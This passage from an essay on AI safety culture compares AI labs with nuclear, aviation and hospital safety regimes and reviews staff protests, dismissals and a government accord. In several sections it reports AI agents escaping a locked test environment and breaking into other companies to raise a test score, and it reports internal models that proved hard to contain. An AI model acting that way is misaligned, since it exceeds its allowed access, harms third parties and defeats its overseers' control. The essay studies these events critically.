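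Real companies have more freedom to test before release, because a bad release can drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Researchers can also make rushing more costly. If rushing cost the company more than 5 million, for example because important staff resigned, testing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. So the strength of the objection depends on how much a company loses by ignoring its researchers, compared with what it gains by being first.

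Commercial pressure can also weaken safety slowly. Leveson's lesson, which Dobbe applies to AI, is that systems tend to drift towards greater risk as their safeguards decay, often under financial or political pressure. A team can skip one test to meet a deadline, see nothing go wrong, and skip it again next time, without any executive deciding to be reckless.

### Manheim's argument

In 2023 the risk researcher David Manheim argued in a paper, *Building a Culture of Safety for AI*, that AI needed a safety culture but would not develop one by itself. He summarised the argument in a post, *Safety culture for AI is important*. In his view, most other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help people at a company act on their concern for safety, but people who do not care turn rules into box-ticking, much as fraudulent companies get through audits and carmakers have cheated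 on emissions tests.

Manheim thought AI companies lacked several things that sustain safety cultures elsewhere. People pay more attention to a danger when they meet it often or when it threatens them personally, as a crash threatens a pilot. Most of the risks of AI are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people. Older industries also use checklists and drills to keep safety in mind. These work best for hazards that everyone recognises, but AI researchers do not agree on what the main hazards are.

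The companies also inherited habits that Manheim considered unhelpful. Academic researchers prize openness and seldom think about risks from their own work, and start-ups like to move fast. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear operators know that a serious safety problem will stop their operations. He saw no such understanding at AI companies and thought they were not hiring people who would create it.

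Part of this account is out of date, because AI companies now have real failures to study and rehearse for, which makes the danger less hypothetical than it was in 2023. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Manheim's point about profit has held up better, since a serious failure at one AI company still does not stop work at the others.

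Because ordinary drills would not be enough, he proposed that companies look for future risks in advance, attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and submit to audits. He recognised that audits help most where leaders already prioritise safety, so the companies that most need them would benefit least. But he thought an audit could at least make a company's lack of safety common knowledge, which might embarrass leaders who would otherwise ignore it.

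### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

Manheim's model for changing an industry was American nuclear power after 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Investigators blamed the way people ran the plant as well as its equipment. Within months the electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every nuclear plant in the country. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, spend days watching people work and then grade the plant. INPO reports the grade to the company's chief executive, and the plants' insurer takes it into account.

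The companies accepted this because another accident anywhere might have closed all of them. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, called them "hostages of each other". American law made them more dependent on each other by requiring all reactor owners to share the cost if damage from one accident exceeded the plant's own insurance, although it capped the total.

INPO's criticism also mattered because plants could not run without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had more power than INPO. In 1987 the commission closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO wrote to the owner's directors to criticise the company's management, and the two most senior executives soon left.

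A commenter on *Safety culture for AI is important* objected that the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents were worse than Three Mile Island and happened after the reforms that followed it. Both plants were outside the United States, so the accidents show that one country's reforms may not protect people elsewhere, not that INPO failed. This matters for AI because companies in several countries are building advanced systems.

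The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is better evidence that commercial pressure can compromise safety despite peer inspection, licensing and two decades of reform. In 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The regulator had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February. The regulator's own inspector general concluded that the agency had done this largely to save the owner money.

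### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines (TWA) jet flew into a hill near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew.

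Aviation authorities responded with a system for sharing reports of such near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first offered to collect the reports itself, but pilots did not trust an agency that could punish them. Since 1976 NASA has collected them instead and removed the names. The FAA agreed not to fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they reported it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident.

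This arrangement made it safer for pilots to report a mistake than to stay silent, so reporting did not take unusual courage. But it worked partly because pilots could lose their licences. AI researchers do not need a licence, so no regulator can protect them in the same way. They have more to fear from their employers, who can respond to an awkward report by dismissing the person who made it.

Aviation also shows that an industry's good habits may fail inside one company. According to Dobbe's paper, congressional investigators found that the causes of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes included conflicts of interest between Boeing and the authorities, and Boeing's excessive influence over its own oversight. After the crashes, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and the affair cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing must have known that a fatal design flaw would be expensive, but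 that penalty was distant and uncertain, and the company was under immediate pressure to match a rival's aircraft.

### What happened when hospitals tried to change their culture

Health care offers the closest thing to experiments on safety culture, because many hospitals have introduced programmes to improve it and measured the results. In 2013 Sallie Weaver and colleagues published a systematic review of 33 such studies in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. Most hospitals trained staff in teamwork and communication. Others sent executives round the wards to ask about hazards, or combined several measures in one unit. In 29 of the studies, researchers reported some improvement in safety culture or patient outcomes.

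Weaver and colleagues nevertheless rated the evidence as weak, because most of the studies only compared the same hospital before and after. Another review that year, by Morello and colleagues, covered 21 studies and found some support for executives' ward visits and for programmes that combined several measures. Most of those studies also had no comparison group running at the same time. Many of the improvements were in staff questionnaire scores, which Schein distrusted as a measure of culture.

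One famous programme shows why comparison groups matter. More than a hundred intensive care units in Michigan introduced a short checklist for inserting catheters, along with training meant to improve their safety culture, and bloodstream infections fell by about two thirds within 18 months. English units later copied the programme, and their infections fell by about 60%. But infections were also falling in English units that had not started it yet, so the programme probably caused only part of the drop. Even in Michigan, nobody could separate the effect of the culture from that of the checklist.

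So a well-run programme can probably improve how hospital staff think about safety, and may prevent some harm. This is modest encouragement for the courses and workshops of 2022, which had a harder task. Hospital programmes reached most of a ward's staff, who then worked together every day under the same managers. A conference workshop reaches a few people from each of many organisations, who then return to colleagues who did not attend.

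### What machine learning research lacks

Nuclear operators and airlines need permission to operate, and regulators can withdraw it. A conference such as NeurIPS can reject a paper, but it cannot stop a company from training a model, and a company that dislikes the conference's standards can publish a report on its own website instead. Conference reviewers also see only what authors choose to submit, whereas a team from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can walk into a plant's control room.

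Secrecy is another obstacle. American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so inspectors from one company weren't competing for another's customers. AI companies compete directly, and a visiting inspector could learn valuable information about how a rival trains its models. Airlines also compete, but they still share information about near misses because NASA removes the names. AI companies could probably share accounts of failures in a similar way, but open inspection by rivals would be much harder to arrange.

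The older industries also had disasters that nobody could dismiss as speculation. The same commenter on Manheim's post had looked into the history of safety cultures and thought people adopted them only after a loss, usually of life. If that is right, Hendrycks is unlikely to get the culture he wanted in place before the first catastrophe. But United's near miss over that hill near Washington offered the same lesson as TWA's crash, so a profession that investigates its near misses may be able to learn without first losing anyone.

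### Resignations and a right to warn

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's research on aligning AI systems much smarter than people until both left in May 2024. Leike then made the best-known protest against an AI company's priorities. He said publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities and had reached a breaking point. His team had struggled to get computing power, although the company had promised 20% of its supply for the problem the year before. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

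OpenAI broke up the team within days. Eleven days after Leike's explanation, the board created a committee on safety and security, which later gained the power to delay a release. The departures may have contributed to this, but OpenAI had other reasons to reassure the public that month. Leike's attitude clearly affected only his own decision to leave, and he went to work on the same problem at Anthropic.

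In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out. They wanted companies to stop punishing employees for criticism about risk and to let them raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted employees to be free to go public if those channels failed.

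Two changes have made it easier for staff at AI companies to object, which is valuable, but neither delayed a model. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had earned. At least one researcher refused anyway. After journalists reported the practice in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and released former employees from the promise. In 2025, California gave legal protection to certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks.

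Employees had shown much greater power in November 2023, though they didn't use it to push for caution. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them trusted Altman, and many also owned shares they were about to sell at a high price. An AI company can hardly resist its staff when nearly all of them agree, but the commercial incentives that influence executives may also influence what the staff want.

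### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed its agents' escape, a much larger group of employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from people at companies building the most advanced models. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. By the next day there were more than 1,200 signatures, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

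The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but they did not ask their employers to slow down. Their choice fits the prisoner's dilemma, since someone who wants everyone to test their models longer may not want to be the only one who does. It also made the letter easy for executives to support. OpenAI's official response, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, accepted that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and offered to help develop the means, but it did not commit the company to any delay of its own.

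OpenAI paused its model training that summer, but Altman attributed this to the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios reported that he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The break-in had more effect in a few days than years of argument had. Attitudes may still have played a part, because a company whose leaders and staff cared less might have treated the break-in as a technical fault and kept training.

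Earlier in 2026, staff had tried to keep rival companies from undercutting one another. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people at the two companies urged their employers to resist similar pressure, while both were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Undercutting had already been a problem in 2018, when staff pressure led Google to withdraw from Project Maven and other contractors took over the work.

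### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent organisation that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

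Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about a new type of model whose reasoning would be harder to monitor. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said senior people had supported this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

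Wang's case was about an executive's email account. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the company's technical staff to remove it, but they had not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers are defending themselves. Companies need to keep some information secret, and a person can care about safety and still break a reasonable rule. But the effect on colleagues depends only partly on who is right. The three wrote that internal policies were still developing during the investigation, and that if people could be dismissed for conduct considered normal a month earlier, everyone would be left "guessing where the line is". The FAA avoided this problem by telling pilots in advance which reports it would protect. Korbak and colleagues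 asked OpenAI to do much the same by setting out how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The episode also shows what safety staff can do and how little protection they have. The three researchers had helped outsiders investigate a serious failure, and Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have continuing access similar to an employee's. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to retreat from such work. Whatever its reason for dismissing them, the company could remove its main technical contact with the investigators without explaining the decision to anyone outside.

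### Models that employees would rather not release

In November 2026 more than two dozen people told Axios about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models, which had proved very hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety, or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

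These accounts are anonymous and come from people who chose to talk, so they don't show what share of the staff agreed. But they make it hard to argue that the people closest to these systems are complacent. Many researchers at the leading companies now take the risk of catastrophe seriously, which may have been Hendrycks's aim.

It is less clear whether their fears have changed what the companies do. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security. That delay is the best example here of a company giving up time for safety, and worried employees may well have argued for it, but Anthropic did not say who or what prompted it. Withholding a model from the public also leaves much of the danger in place. The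 agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an internal test, and Anthropic itself pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

### Why researchers' norms still matter

The best reply to the commercial objection is that AI companies compete for researchers as well as customers. Few people can train the most advanced models, and a company that loses a group of them to a rival falls behind. In the example of the two companies, researchers could make rushing a net disadvantage by leaving a company that rushes. The wider profession's norms also affect whom a company can recruit and what its recruits will put up with.

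But resignation is a risky way to use this power. Suppose that 300 of a company's 1,000 researchers care strongly about safety, and half of them leave in protest. The share who care falls from 30% to about 18%, so the next dispute will be easier for the executives to win. The people who leave may strengthen a more careful rival, as Leike's move to Anthropic perhaps did, but that helps only if the careful company has some influence over the careless one. A credible threat to leave can change a decision without the company losing these researchers, and the threat is more credible if many people make it together.

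Another reply is that rules work only if people are willing to follow them. An auditor cannot read every message or repeat every test, and depends on employees to point out what is missing. In Manheim's examples of fraudulent accounts and rigged emissions tests, people inside the company knew what the inspectors did not. Regulation could require a company to test for dangerous behaviour, but someone still has to design a test that might produce an unwelcome result. On this view, the main value of a safety culture may be to make outside pressure work.

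### Six companies and a deadline

In September 2026 six US companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord on AI safety with the White House. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, reported doubts about how anyone would enforce it. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to some dates, and each promised that by 31 December it would set up a team to oversee its models' safety and hire an outside auditor.

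The companies are to announce a timetable for technical controls by the same date. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". What happened to Hugging Face can fairly be described as this kind of access. The companies promised to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then.

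Government pressure got six competitors to accept the same obligations on the same dates, which researchers' attitudes had not done. No company has to worry that hiring an auditor will put it behind the other five. Some of them already had safety teams and outside evaluators, so the accord probably requires the biggest changes from the companies that had done the least. More than a thousand researchers had asked the government to get involved two months before the accord, so they may deserve a little of the credit, although any government would have found the break-in at Hugging Face hard to ignore.

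The commitments are still much weaker than the arrangements in nuclear power. They are voluntary and set no deadline for the audits, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each company hires its own auditor and may be tempted to choose a lenient one. The commitments also state no penalty for ignoring the auditor, whereas a reactor owner who ignores a bad inspection can lose the right to run the plant.

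An auditor will also need employees who speak frankly, and after October some of them may hesitate. The companies could reassure them by publishing rules on what staff may tell an auditor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. The first real test will come when an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that is ready for release while a competitor is about to launch its own.
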